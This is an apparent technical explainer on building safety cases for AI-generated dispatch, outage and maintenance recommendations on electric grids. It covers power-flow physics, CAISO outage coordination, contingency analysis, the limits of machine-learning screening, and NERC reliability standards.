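# Safety cases for AI recommendations in electric grid operations and maintenance

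## How a power grid is planned and run

An electric grid is the network of lines, transformers and switches that carries power from generators to customers. The organisations that run grids have relied on computers for decades and have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, read requests to take equipment out of service, propose how much each generator should produce, and rank equipment for repair. A bad recommendation can damage equipment, black out a region or put a repair crew next to a live conductor. Anyone who plans to rely on these recommendations should explain why doing so is safe enough.

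A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It opens with a claim, for example that a program may propose dates for line maintenance without raising the risk of a blackout. The evidence might be test results and operating records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. A safety case also states its conditions of use, which are easy to overlook. A year of trials on one company's lines, with an engineer reviewing every date, gives little evidence that the program would be safe on another network, or on the same network without that review.

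### Balance, flow and failure

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so customers consume electricity the instant generators produce it. *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes each of North America's four large grids as essentially one machine. The conventional generators in such a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning turbines lose energy making up the shortfall, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Too much supply speeds them up. The inertia of the rotating mass resists these changes and gives other generators a few seconds to respond. If the frequency strays too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and automatic relays cut off customers to restore the balance.

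Matching the totals does not settle where the power goes. A common shorthand, which appears in *Introduction to the Energy Industry*, has electricity following the path of least impedance, impedance being a line's opposition to alternating current. More exactly, power takes every path open to it and divides among them, with more on the paths of lower impedance. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, gives the simplified equation that dispatch software commonly uses for the flow from station *i* to station *j*:

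*F*ᵢⱼ = *Ω*ᵢⱼ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)

Here *Ω* is the line's susceptance (roughly, how readily it carries alternating current), and each *θ* is a voltage phase angle, the position of the voltage wave at that end of the line relative to a common reference. Generation, demand and connections across the whole network together determine the angles. Two lines that join the same two stations have the same angle difference, so they share the power in proportion to their susceptances. If 900 megawatts must flow between the stations and the first line has twice the susceptance of the second, the first carries 600 megawatts and the second 300. If the first line fails, the second carries all 900, even if that exceeds its rating. To reduce the power on a line, an operator has to change generation on either side of it, switch other lines in or out, or use one of the few devices that alter flows directly, such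 as phase-shifting transformers. Engineers call the calculation of voltages and line loadings for a whole network a power flow.

An overload is more current than a line or transformer can carry without overheating. A hot line stretches and sags, and it may come close enough to a tree for current to arc to the ground. If that happens, protective relays disconnect the line.

Voltage can fall too low or rise too high, depending largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, and heavily loaded lines absorb it. If a region runs short, its voltage sags and its lines need more current to deliver the same power. The extra current makes the lines absorb still more reactive power, and the voltage keeps falling until it cannot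 recover, which is called voltage collapse. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Overvoltage, a voltage higher than equipment can tolerate, breaks down insulation, and generators disconnect to avoid the damage. If those generators were absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further.

In a cascading failure, each disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still in service, which then disconnects too. According to FERC, the blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio and cascaded through eastern Canada into New York and New England. To prevent such failures, operators keep the system within operating limits, which are bounds on loading, voltage and stability. They also leave enough margin for the system to stay within those limits after a contingency, which is the sudden loss of a piece of equipment. A system has N-1 security if it would stay within its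 limits after the loss of any one listed element.

### Who decides

North American rules divide the work among several roles. The equipment owner maintains the lines and transformers. The transmission operator runs a particular network in real time and keeps it within its limits. The balancing authority matches generation to demand in its area and holds reserves. The reliability coordinator watches a wide region and can overrule the others. One organisation may hold several of these roles. Some regional organisations operate transmission for the companies that own it, while other companies both own and operate their lines, according to the *Functional Model FAQ* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards. In Europe, a transmission system operator usually owns, operates and balances the high-voltage network.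 Regional coordination centres study plans across borders, but each transmission system operator remains responsible for secure operation.

Control-room staff see the grid only through instruments and software. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list the main tools. A telemetry and remote-control system collects readings and operates switches. A state estimator combines imperfect measurements with a network model to estimate the grid's present condition. Other analysis tools start from this estimate, including a program that repeatedly tests what would happen if equipment failed.

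### One line's maintenance

A California company that wants to replace the insulators on a 230-kilovolt line next April needs a planned outage, in which the line is deliberately taken out of service, ordinarily without interrupting customers' supply. *Transmission Outages* (2023), published by the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which operates most of the state's grid, describes the steps. The owner submits its proposed outages by July 1 of the preceding year. Each request gives the start and end times, the nature of the work and how quickly the line could return to service in an emergency. If the line will be out of service, the owner must also model the switch positions so that the studies represent the network as it will be during the work. The request for a line of 200 kilovolts or more is due at least 30 days before the month in which the outage begins.

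CAISO's planners and the reliability coordinator then study the outage. CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western grid, under the name RC West. CAISO's *Outage Coordination Process* (2020) sets a series of study windows, which run as follows for work in April.

| Coordinator's study | Deadline for the request | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range | Start of January 1 | By the end of January |
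| Mid-range | Start of February 15 | By the end of February |
| Short-range | Start of the Monday one week before the week of the work | Within three business days |
| Next-day | 8 a.m. on the business day before | By 2 p.m. |

Utilities may skip the long-range and mid-range windows but must use the short-range window for planned work. Between that window and the next-day study, the coordinator normally checks again two days ahead, and also three days ahead when it sees a need, according to CAISO's *Operations Planning Analysis (Next Day)* (2023).

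Outage work cannot go ahead unless a study has demonstrated acceptable performance both before and after a contingency. When the utility's study and the coordinator's disagree and nobody can find a technical error in either, CAISO's rule is that the most conservative study should prevail. The process therefore already includes a second calculation by a separate organisation and a rule for resolving conflicts between the two.

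On the morning of the work, a CAISO dispatcher reviews all the day's outages and runs another power flow if necessary. Lines of 500 kilovolts or more always need the dispatcher's final approval. The 230-kilovolt line needs it in some cases, such as when its outage affects the market or CAISO has grouped it with another outage. Otherwise, if the earlier studies cleared the work, the owner may start at the scheduled hour and report that it has done so. Since April 2026, RC West has also kept a list of equipment whose outages need RC West's approval before clearance, according to CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedure RC0320* (2026).

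Operators then open the circuit breakers, which can interrupt the current, and then the disconnect switches, which isolate the line. The crew tests the conductors for voltage and connects them to the ground before anyone touches them. When the work is done, the crew removes the grounds and the owner asks to return the line to service. The dispatcher checks that conditions allow it, because reconnecting a line also changes the flows on neighbouring lines, and the operators close the switches and breakers.

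Generator outages go through much the same process as line outages. CAISO's *Generation Outages* (2026) sets an October 15 deadline for yearly outage plans and requires final approval on the day of any outage that removes 50 megawatts or more. The reliability coordinator makes the final decision on both line and generator outages.

### The dispatch cycle

A faster, parallel cycle produces the dispatch plan, a schedule of how much each generator, battery or controllable load will produce or consume in each interval. The cycle starts the day before because many plants cannot start on demand. FERC notes that a gas turbine can be running within minutes, while a steam plant may need several hours. The balancing authority, or the market operator acting with it, therefore runs a day-ahead calculation called unit commitment to decide which generators will be on in each hour.

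In real time, a second calculation, economic dispatch, adjusts the output of the units already running. The software looks for the lowest-cost set of outputs that balances supply and demand at every point of the network, with flows that obey the equation above and stay within the line limits. *A WECC-based Model for Simulating Two-stage Market Clearing with High-temporal-resolution* (Zheng and Xu, 2023) reproduces this two-stage arrangement for the western grid, with hourly steps for commitment and five-minute steps for dispatch. Its model covers 2,403 generating assets, which gives some idea of the size of a single plan. In New England, the real-time market clears a much smaller volume than the day-ahead market, according to Ferris; most of the plan already exists by midnight, and the five-minute runs correct it.

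California runs several processes between its day-ahead market and its five-minute dispatch, including an hour-ahead process and a fifteen-minute market. CAISO's *Market Disruption Report* (2024) names every step in the sequence and lists ways staff can intervene, such as removing bids to prevent a disruption. Between the five-minute instructions, automatic generation control adjusts selected generators every few seconds to hold the frequency, without a person approving each adjustment. European practice differs in the middle of the cycle. Power exchanges fix most schedules a day ahead, and the transmission system operator then orders changes where the resulting flows would exceed a limit or the system drifts out of balance.

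The network model connects the two cycles. Once CAISO's planners have approved the April outage, they enter its effects as constraints in the market software, which then calculates that day's dispatch with the line out of service. If the entry names the wrong line, the software will treat that line as out and the line that is actually out as available.

### What an AI may recommend, and how far it may act

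AI can contribute a dispatch plan, an outage plan or a maintenance priority, and errors in these take effect on different timescales. An error in a dispatch plan can overload a line within minutes. An outage plan proposes which equipment to remove from service, when, and with what switching. A poor one leaves the grid weak for days, though several organisations have usually had weeks to object to it. A maintenance priority ranks equipment for inspection, repair or replacement, and the dangerous error is ranking something too low. For example, a neglected transformer fails a year later, and nothing alerts anyone to the mistake before then.

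The harm also depends on how much the program is allowed to do by itself. It may only advise a person, who weighs its output with other information and decides whether to act. It may prepare an action and carry it out after a person approves. Or it may act without approval, with people checking afterwards, if at all. Grids have long used automation that acts without approval in protective relays and generation control, but those devices follow rules that engineers wrote and can test one at a time. Control-room staff have been slow to accept newer tools. One of Cassiadoro and colleagues' conditions for acceptance is that staff can take manual control when a tool malfunctions.

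A program may have different permissions for different tasks, and a permission's label can be misleading. For example, an operator who must approve a new dispatch plan every five minutes has little time to do more than look for something odd.

### Physics checks and field checks

Independent physical verification can mean a physics check or a field check. A physics check recalculates a plan's effects from the equations of the network, separately from the AI that proposed the plan. For the April outage, it would be a power flow calculation with the line removed, repeated for the loss of each of the other listed elements. A field check is a measurement, test or inspection of the equipment itself, such as the crew's voltage test before it grounds the line or an oil sample from a transformer.

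Power flow calculations and field tests cannot replace each other. A voltage test on an isolated line won't show that a neighbouring line would overload if a generator failed that afternoon, and a power flow calculation won't show that a disconnect switch has jammed half open. How much each check matters depends on the recommendation. A five-minute dispatch plan leaves no time to send anyone out, so checking it depends almost entirely on the calculation. Checking a maintenance priority depends mostly on field tests, because the network equations don't include the condition of a transformer's insulation. An outage plan needs the calculation before approval and the field test before anyone touches the line.

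A physics check run in separate software is not fully independent of the AI if both use the same network model. If that model shows a line in service that a crew opened yesterday, the AI's plan can pass the check and still be wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats both a plan and the check on it. Remote measurements can have the same problem. A voltage reading comes from the equipment, but if the AI has already used it, reading it again adds no information. A crew that tests the line with its own tester gets information that does not depend on the faulty model.

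## Contingency analysis: testing a plan against the loss of equipment

Contingency analysis calculates whether a grid would stay within its limits after losing a piece of equipment. Control rooms repeat it every few minutes for the grid's current state, and planners run it for a future day, such as the day of the April line outage. It is the main physics check on an AI's dispatch or outage plan, so a safety case that relies on it must state which failures the analysis can detect.

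### The calculation, step by step

A real-time run starts with measurements. Voltages, power flows and breaker positions arrive from the substations every few seconds, some of them wrong or late. The state estimator then looks for the set of voltages and angles, *x*, that fits the readings best. The usual method is to minimise

Σₖ (*z*ₖ − *h*ₖ(*x*))² / *σ*ₖ²

where *z*ₖ is a reading, *h*ₖ(*x*) is the value that the network equations give for that reading if the state is *x*, and *σ*ₖ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters therefore count for more. A reading that disagrees badly with its neighbours leaves a large remainder, and the software can discard it. A wrong breaker position is harder to catch because it changes the functions *h* themselves. For a future day there are no measurements, so planners use forecast demand, a dispatch plan and the expected switch positions instead.

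The software solves a power flow for this starting condition, which engineers call the base case. Then, for each contingency on a list, it removes the equipment from the model, solves the power flow again, and compares every voltage and line loading with its limit. Lines often have a higher limit for the period after a contingency because a conductor takes time to heat up. *EPIGRIDS* (Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues, 2026) documents seven realistic but fictitious US grids in which every line has both a base-case rating and a post-contingency rating.

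If a contingency would break a limit, operators can take a preventive approach and change the plan beforehand, so that the system would stay within limits with no further adjustment. They can instead take a corrective approach, keeping the plan and preparing an action to take if the loss occurs. This is usually cheaper, but it works only if there is time to act and the action succeeds.

### The equations and their shortcut

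A bus is a point in the network where lines, generators and loads connect. At each bus *i*, the full alternating-current (AC) power-flow equations balance active power *P* and reactive power *Q*:

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ [*G*ᵢⱼ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + *B*ᵢⱼ sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)]

*Q*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ [*G*ᵢⱼ sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) − *B*ᵢⱼ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)]

*P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are generation minus demand at the bus, *V* is voltage and *θ* is its phase angle. *G* and *B* describe how the network's lines and transformers connect the buses. *P* and *Q* are known at a load bus, and *P* and *V* are known at a generator bus. One reference bus has a fixed voltage and an angle of zero, and its generator makes up the network's losses. The equations can't be solved directly, so software normally uses the Newton-Raphson method, which starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the two sides agree. Removing a line changes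 *G* and *B*, so the software has to solve the equations again. A full study of *L* line outages therefore takes *L* + 1 solutions.

The common shortcut is the DC approximation, which, despite its name, does not model direct current. It ignores resistance, holds every voltage at its nominal value, and replaces the sine of each angle difference with the angle difference. It models only active power, and the flow on each line follows the dispatch equation from the previous section, with susceptance *Ω* = 1/*x*, where *x* is the line's reactance.

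Because the DC equations are linear, engineers can work out the effect of an outage without solving the network again. A power transfer distribution factor (PTDF) is the share of a transfer between two buses that flows on a given line. The line outage distribution factor (LODF) is the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line. For a failed line *ℓ* and a surviving line *k*,

LODFₖ,ℓ = PTDFₖ / (1 − PTDFℓ)

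with both PTDFs taken for a transfer between the two ends of *ℓ*. The new flow on *k* is its old flow plus LODFₖ,ℓ times the old flow on *ℓ*. The formula needs PTDFℓ to be less than 1. Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, prove that it is, unless losing the line would split the network in two. In that case it equals exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and the outage needs separate treatment.

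These factors are quick to use, but they leave out several things that *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) lists: voltage violations, shifts in reactive power, losses, and breaches of limits on apparent power. Apparent power combines active power (*P*) and reactive power (*Q*) as √(*P*² + *Q*²). A line with a limit of 600 megavolt-amperes passes a DC study at 580 megawatts, but if it also carries 200 megavars of reactive power, its apparent power is about 614 megavolt-amperes, which is over the limit.

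### Three lines and two plans

Suppose three parallel lines, A, B and C, connect a group of generators to a city. Their reactances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and their post-contingency ratings are 600, 600 and 400 megawatts. Flow divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so a transfer of 1,000 megawatts puts 400 on A, 400 on B and 200 on C. Every line is well below its rating, so the plan looks safe.

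If A fails, the LODF from A to B is 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or two-thirds. B's flow rises to 400 + ⅔ × 400 = 667 megawatts, which is 67 over its rating, while C's rises to 333. The plan therefore fails the N-1 test. If either A or B fails, the other carries two-thirds of the transfer, so the largest secure transfer is 600 ÷ ⅔ = 900 megawatts.

Taking a line out for maintenance changes the factors, and the limit with them.

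| Lines in service | Worst single loss | Consequence | Largest secure transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A or B | The other carries two-thirds of the transfer | 900 MW |
| A and B | A or B | The other carries all of it | 600 MW |
| B and C | B | C carries all of it | 400 MW |

Taking A out lowers the limit by 500 megawatts, although A would have carried only 360 of the original 900. Outage and dispatch plans therefore have to be approved together. Suppose one team approves a 900-megawatt dispatch on a model with all three lines in service, and another approves A's outage on a forecast transfer of 350 megawatts. Both calculations are correct. When both plans take effect, B carries 600 megawatts and C carries 300, without an overload. If B then fails, C has to carry all 900 megawatts but is rated for only 400. An AI that proposes either plan needs the other as an input, and so does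 the physics check.

An unplanned loss of A has the same effect on the limit. At 900 megawatts the system survives the loss, with B exactly at its rating, but is no longer secure against another. Operators have to cut the transfer to 400 megawatts to restore N-1 security.

### Thermal, voltage and stability limits

The ratings in this example are thermal limits, which keep conductors and transformers from overheating. Heat builds up over minutes, so it is enough to study the settled flows after each contingency. A DC calculation is often adequate for a first look if reactive flows are small.

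Voltage limits require the AC equations. The reactive power that a line absorbs grows with the square of its current, so losing A at a constant transfer raises the total absorbed by the lines by about two-thirds. Something at the receiving end has to supply the difference. Assume that the reactances are on the customary base of 100 megavolt-amperes, that the city draws no reactive power, and that it has no equipment to support its voltage. The most power that can reach it is then

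*P*ₘₐₓ = *V*² / (2*X*)

where *V* is the voltage at the sending end and *X* is the lines' combined reactance. With all three lines in service, *X* is 0.04 and the maximum is 1,250 megawatts. Without A, *X* is 0.067 and the maximum is 750. The 900-megawatt plan that passed the thermal test would therefore end in voltage collapse if A failed, and a DC study would give no sign of it.

Planners look for this kind of limit by raising the transfer in steps and solving the AC equations for every contingency at each step. They stop when a voltage goes out of bounds or the equations have no solution, and then subtract a margin. But the Newton-Raphson method sometimes fails on a stressed network that does have a solution, so when a calculation fails, somebody has to find out whether there is no solution or the method just didn't find it.

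A stability limit keeps generators turning in step with one another through a disturbance. Power flows describe the settled states before and after a fault, but they don't show whether the system can get from one to the other. For that, engineers run a time-domain simulation, which follows each generator's motion in steps of a few milliseconds. Its core is the swing equation:

(2*H*/*ω*₀) d²*δ*/d*t*² = *P*ₘ − *P*ₑ

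*H* measures the machine's inertia, *ω*₀ is its normal speed and *δ* is the angle of its rotor. *P*ₘ is the mechanical power going in and *P*ₑ is the electrical power coming out. A short circuit near a power plant cuts *P*ₑ sharply while *P*ₘ stays the same, so the rotor speeds up. If the breakers take too long to isolate the fault, the rotor gets too far ahead to be pulled back. The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last without this happening. Because these simulations are slow, engineers usually run them in advance and give the control room a simple cap on the transfer.

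### What a clean result leaves untested

A clean result means that every listed contingency, as modelled, leaves the grid within the limits under study. Most multiple failures are not on the list. The largest grid that Snodgrass and colleagues document, which covers the eastern United States, has 88,429 lines, 37,717 transformers and 6,773 generators in service. That comes to about 133,000 single failures and nearly nine billion pairs. Operators typically study the single failures and a small number of multiple ones that they have picked by rule of thumb, according to Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*. (An N-k contingency is the simultaneous loss of *k* pieces of equipment.)

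An ordinary study also assumes that only the listed equipment disconnects. Suppose someone mistakenly set B's protective relay to disconnect it at 580 megawatts. At a transfer of 900 megawatts, the loss of A puts 600 on B. That is just within B's rating, so the plan passes the study, but the relay disconnects B, leaving C to carry the full 900.

Some newer methods include protection. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a screening method that uses a linear model of the grid's dynamics to predict whether voltage swings after one event will make further plants disconnect. In tests on 185 events on benchmark systems, the method missed none of the disconnections that full simulation produced, but it raised 264 false alarms. It ran 9 to 42 times faster than the simulation. However, it clears an event only for a limited time window. In one test, it cleared an event for two seconds, and all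 four plants disconnected between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the event.

Generators may not behave as the model assumes either. The usual preventive formulation assumes that after a contingency, every generator except the one at the reference bus holds its active output, and that its reactive output can vary up to a stated limit. A real machine may reach its limit sooner or disconnect. Small modelling choices can also change the results greatly. Snodgrass and colleagues publish their Texas grid in three file formats, one of which stores reactive demand as a constant when it should vary with voltage. Solving the power flow from that file without the generators' reactive limits changes the computed voltages by up to 6% of nominal and shows 21 lines or transformers overloaded.

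A power flow also cannot reveal oscillations, because its equations do not include time. Groups of generators in distant regions can swing against one another, and the swings normally die away within seconds. If controls are badly tuned or transfers are very heavy, the swings can grow until equipment disconnects, even though every steady state in the study was acceptable. Engineers test for this by separately calculating how quickly each natural mode of oscillation decays.

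### Screening with machine learning

Most contingencies are harmless, so most of the computing time is spent on cases that turn out to be fine. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) reports that only 3% of about 152,000 simulated scenarios had any consequences, though all were more severe than an ordinary single failure. Screening uses a fast method to decide which cases need the full calculation. A false alarm wastes some computing time, but a missed violation is much worse because nobody runs the full calculation that would have revealed it.

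A fixed list of the most frequent contingencies is a poor screen. In *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning*, Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues (2026) identified the contingencies that affected the secure dispatch of a 60-bus test grid at each of 5,000 operating points. The 15 most frequent contingencies made up 91% of all occurrences, but only 36% of the operating points had all their relevant contingencies among those 15. One contingency affected the dispatch at only three of the 5,000 points.

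Alizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a graph attention network, a neural network that passes information between neighbouring buses, to predict the relevant contingencies from the state of the grid. They set its threshold low to favour false alarms over misses. The model kept about half of the candidates and missed none of the relevant ones in 250 test states. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one state in 80, at 95% confidence. The test states also came from the same source as the training states, with each load varied by up to 20%, so they give no evidence of how the model performs on a grid with a line already out for maintenance.

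This screen shrinks an optimisation that looks for the cheapest dispatch able to withstand every contingency. On a 118-bus grid, using only the relevant contingencies and limits cut the solution time from 152 seconds to 30 and left no violations. When Alizadeh and colleagues tolerated small violations, the time fell to 21 seconds, but each solution had two violations on average. After the optimisation, they run a full AC assessment of every contingency, add any violations beyond the tolerance to the problem, and solve it again. A miss by the network therefore adds solution time, because the full assessment checks every contingency before a dispatch reaches the grid.

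Other methods predict the voltages after an outage, and the choice of accuracy measure matters for them. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports the share of real voltage violations that its model detected, which was 98% on grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses, even with three elements out at once. The rival model in the same test missed more violations as the grids grew and more elements were out.

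Many papers report average errors, which do not show how many violations a model would miss. If the lower voltage limit is 0.95 of nominal and the true value is 0.948, a model that predicts 0.952 is off by only 0.004 but misses the violation. Average errors also tend to grow with the number of outages. For a five-bus grid, *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports a mean error in voltage angle of 0.25 degrees under normal conditions, 0.46 with one element out and 0.70 with two.

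Rahman and Kekatos avoid having to train a neural network on every possible outage. The equations for a grid that has lost a line are the same as those for the intact grid with some extra power injected at the line's two ends. The size of the injection depends on the voltages after the outage, which are unknown at the start. Their program predicts the voltages with a neural network trained only on the intact grid, recalculates the injection, and repeats until the voltages converge. On a synthetic Texas grid of 6,717 buses, this took no more than 20 rounds for the outages they examined. The method was much more accurate than the DC approximation and much faster than Newton-Raphson.

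The iteration can settle on a wrong answer. If the network's error on the intact grid is at most *ε*, Rahman and Kekatos show that the iteration can amplify it to as much as *ε* / (1 − *L*), where *L* is the fraction of one round's error that can carry into the next. When *L* is 0.9, the error could be ten times as large. In earlier work on a 118-bus grid, Rahman and colleagues could certify in advance that the iteration would settle for every outage tested. That is useful, but the error can still be amplified.

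The speed comparison also needs care, because Rahman and Kekatos ran the neural network on a high-end graphics processor and Newton-Raphson on eight processes on a conventional processor. Conventional solvers are also improving. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) presents a fast AC method without machine learning and compares it with the purpose-built batch tools in existing software, all solving to the same tolerance. A machine-learning screen should be compared with solvers like these before anyone accepts its errors in exchange for speed.

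False alarms can eliminate most of the speedup from screening. In the 152,000-scenario study, a perfect screen would have made the work 20 times faster. The actual screen missed only 4% of the total risk, but it sent so many harmless cases to full simulation that the work was only 1.94 times faster.

One way to limit misses is to let the screen abstain when a state is unfamiliar. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) describes a method that estimates critical clearing times from an archive of past simulations. The method sends a state to the slower full simulation if any estimate is below 200 milliseconds or if the archive has nothing suitable for one of the contingencies.

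Christianson and colleagues trained a classifier that provably never passes an unsafe state under the DC approximation. Under that approximation, the safe combinations of generation and demand form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. They used a type of neural network whose predicted safe region is also convex, which makes it practical to calculate whether the predicted region lies entirely inside the true one. If it doesn't, the training procedure shrinks the predicted region until it fits. On a 39-bus grid, the classifier was 10 to 20 times faster than checking each contingency and wrongly rejected 2–5% of safe states. The guarantee does not cover voltage or stability, and the proof does not carry over to the AC equations because the true safe region under them is generally not convex.

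### The case for studying more failures

The best argument for fast screening is that it could extend contingency analysis to multiple failures that operators now ignore. In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model to propose damaging combinations of outages for the current state of the grid, which an AC power flow then tests. On a 39-bus grid, trying every combination of six outages took 197 minutes. Their method produced its results in about half a second, but the generator proposes only a sample of up to 200 cases, while the exhaustive search covers them all.

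Mai and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing the size of the sample. If each proposal has a probability of at least *p* of being severe, and the proposals are independent, the chance that *B* of them include no severe case is at most (1 − *p*)ᴮ. To keep that chance below *δ*, an operator needs

*B* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *p*)

With *p* at one half and *δ* at 0.1%, ten proposals are enough. The paper presents *δ* as the probability of missing severe contingencies, but the formula bounds only the chance of finding none at all. An operator could find one dangerous combination, satisfy the rule, and leave a hundred others undiscovered.

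Despite this weakness, the argument holds for failures that nobody currently studies. If a screen catches only some of the dangerous pairs of failures, the operator still has more warning than before. For single failures, however, the full calculation is already feasible. Snodgrass and colleagues completed an AC analysis of every outage of a single component on all seven of their grids, including the one with 78,484 buses. Replacing that analysis with a screen that misses 2% of violations would weaken the check. When screening pairs, the operator would still need to confirm each flagged pair with an AC solution and could not treat unflagged pairs as safe.

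## What the rules require of an outage or dispatch plan

In North America, studying the possible loss of equipment is a legal duty. FERC approves NERC's reliability standards for the United States, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. In 2024, more than 1,800 organisations were on NERC's register and together were subject to more than 100 standards, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy about AI. Each standard assigns duties to organisations registered for a role, such as transmission operator or reliability coordinator. None of the standards discussed here mentions AI. A registered organisation may therefore use AI to produce a study or a plan, but it remains responsible for meeting the standard and for any penalty.

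Engineers refer to the standards by code. NERC's *Transmission Operations* is TOP-001, its *Outage Coordination* is IRO-017, and its IRO-018-1(i) covers the quality of a reliability coordinator's data and analysis. The table lists these and the other standards that most directly affect a plan.

| Standard | Who must do what | When | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC-011 | The reliability coordinator documents how to set operating limits and which contingencies to study | Before anyone uses the limits | The dated method |
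| TOP-002 | The transmission operator studies the next day and plans for any limit it expects to exceed; the balancing authority plans generation, demand and reserves | Daily | Dated power-flow results and plans |
| IRO-008 | The reliability coordinator studies the next day for its wider area and assesses the grid in real time | Daily, and at least every 30 minutes | Dated studies and logs |
| IRO-017 | The reliability coordinator runs an outage process, which transmission operators and balancing authorities follow | By the coordinator's own deadlines | The process document, plus three years of messages and logs |
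| TOP-001 | The transmission operator assesses the grid in real time and acts when it exceeds a limit | At least every 30 minutes | Logs of each assessment and each response |
| TOP-010(i), IRO-018(i) | Operators and coordinators check the quality of their data and analysis, and monitor the alarm software | Continuously | Written procedures, logs, checklists |
| PER-003 | Organisations staff their real-time desks with certified operators | On every shift | Certificates and rosters |
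| CIP series | Organisations protect the computers that could harm the grid | Continuously, with fixed intervals for some checks | Inventories, change records, test results |

### Limits, next-day studies and outages

FAC-011, the standard on operating limits, comes first because every later study compares the grid with those limits. It requires the coordinator's method to cover equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. The method must also name the contingencies to be studied, including the loss of any single generator, line, transformer or shunt device (equipment that raises or lowers voltage). An AI could help to calculate a stability limit, but the coordinator has to adopt the method and give it to the companies that use it. TOP-001, another NERC standard, requires transmission operators to apply the coordinator's method in both next-day and real-time studies, and to follow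 the more restrictive limit where two differ. A machine-learning screen that skips some of the listed contingencies therefore creates a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the company would have to show that it had still studied the full set.

NERC calls the next-day study an operational planning analysis. Its glossary defines this as an evaluation of expected conditions, before and after a contingency, that reflects inputs such as load forecasts, generation, planned outages, equipment ratings and the known state of protection systems. The evaluation may come from internal systems or a third party. The definition does not require solving the power-flow equations, so a company could argue that a surrogate model, a machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower calculation, satisfies TOP-002. The standard gives this argument some support because it lists dated power-flow results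 as only one example of acceptable evidence, but an auditor might well reject it. An AI could also draft the operating plan that follows from the study, but the transmission operator would still have to tell each company its part in the plan and send the plan to the reliability coordinator.

Under IRO-008, the coordinator then does its own study of the next day's operations. The two organisations don't have to use different software or network models, and both may buy their studies from the same third party. If they do, an error in that supplier's model could go undetected in both studies.

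The outage process in IRO-017 covers the period from the next day to about a year ahead. NERC leaves much of its content to the reliability coordinator, which decides when companies submit outages, how it evaluates the combined effect of line and generator outages, and how the organisations resolve conflicts. CAISO's study windows are one such process. Planners who look further ahead must send their assessments to the coordinator and work with it to solve any problems a planned outage causes. An AI could propose dates, find conflicts and rank the alternatives at every stage. The records would show that the April line outage went through each step on time, but they need not include the AI's reasons for choosing April or the other dates it rejected.

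### Real-time assessments and the duty to act

A real-time assessment evaluates the grid as it is now and as it would be after each contingency. TOP-001 allows up to 30 minutes between assessments. California's dispatch software issues a new plan every five minutes, so six plans could take effect between two assessments without breaching the rule. Control rooms normally run contingency analysis much more often than every 30 minutes, but compliance with TOP-001 does not guarantee this, so a safety case for AI dispatch should state the actual interval.

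When monitoring or an assessment shows that the grid has exceeded a limit, the transmission operator must start its operating plan to correct the problem and tell the reliability coordinator what it did. NERC adds a deadline for the most serious limits, those whose breach could lead to instability or cascading failure. The operator may exceed each of these only for a set time, which is never more than 30 minutes.

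An AI could choose the corrective action, and the company could automate that action on its own equipment. Orders to other companies are different because NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Under TOP-001, generator operators, balancing authorities and distribution companies must obey a transmission operator's instruction unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A message that an AI sends on its own does not fit the definition, so the recipient may have no duty under this standard to follow it, although market rules can separately oblige a generator to follow automated dispatch. If a person passes on an AI's bad recommendation as an instruction, power plant staff can refuse it if it would damage their equipment, but they must report that they cannot comply.

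It is less clear whether software alone can carry out the assessment. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), an article from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes it as a human assessment of results from the state estimator and contingency analysis, together with other information. If either program fails, somebody must still make the assessment. NERC's definition does not mention a person and allows third-party services, as it does for next-day studies. The article is non-binding advice, but a company that automated the whole assessment would have to persuade auditors who may share ReliabilityFirst's reading.

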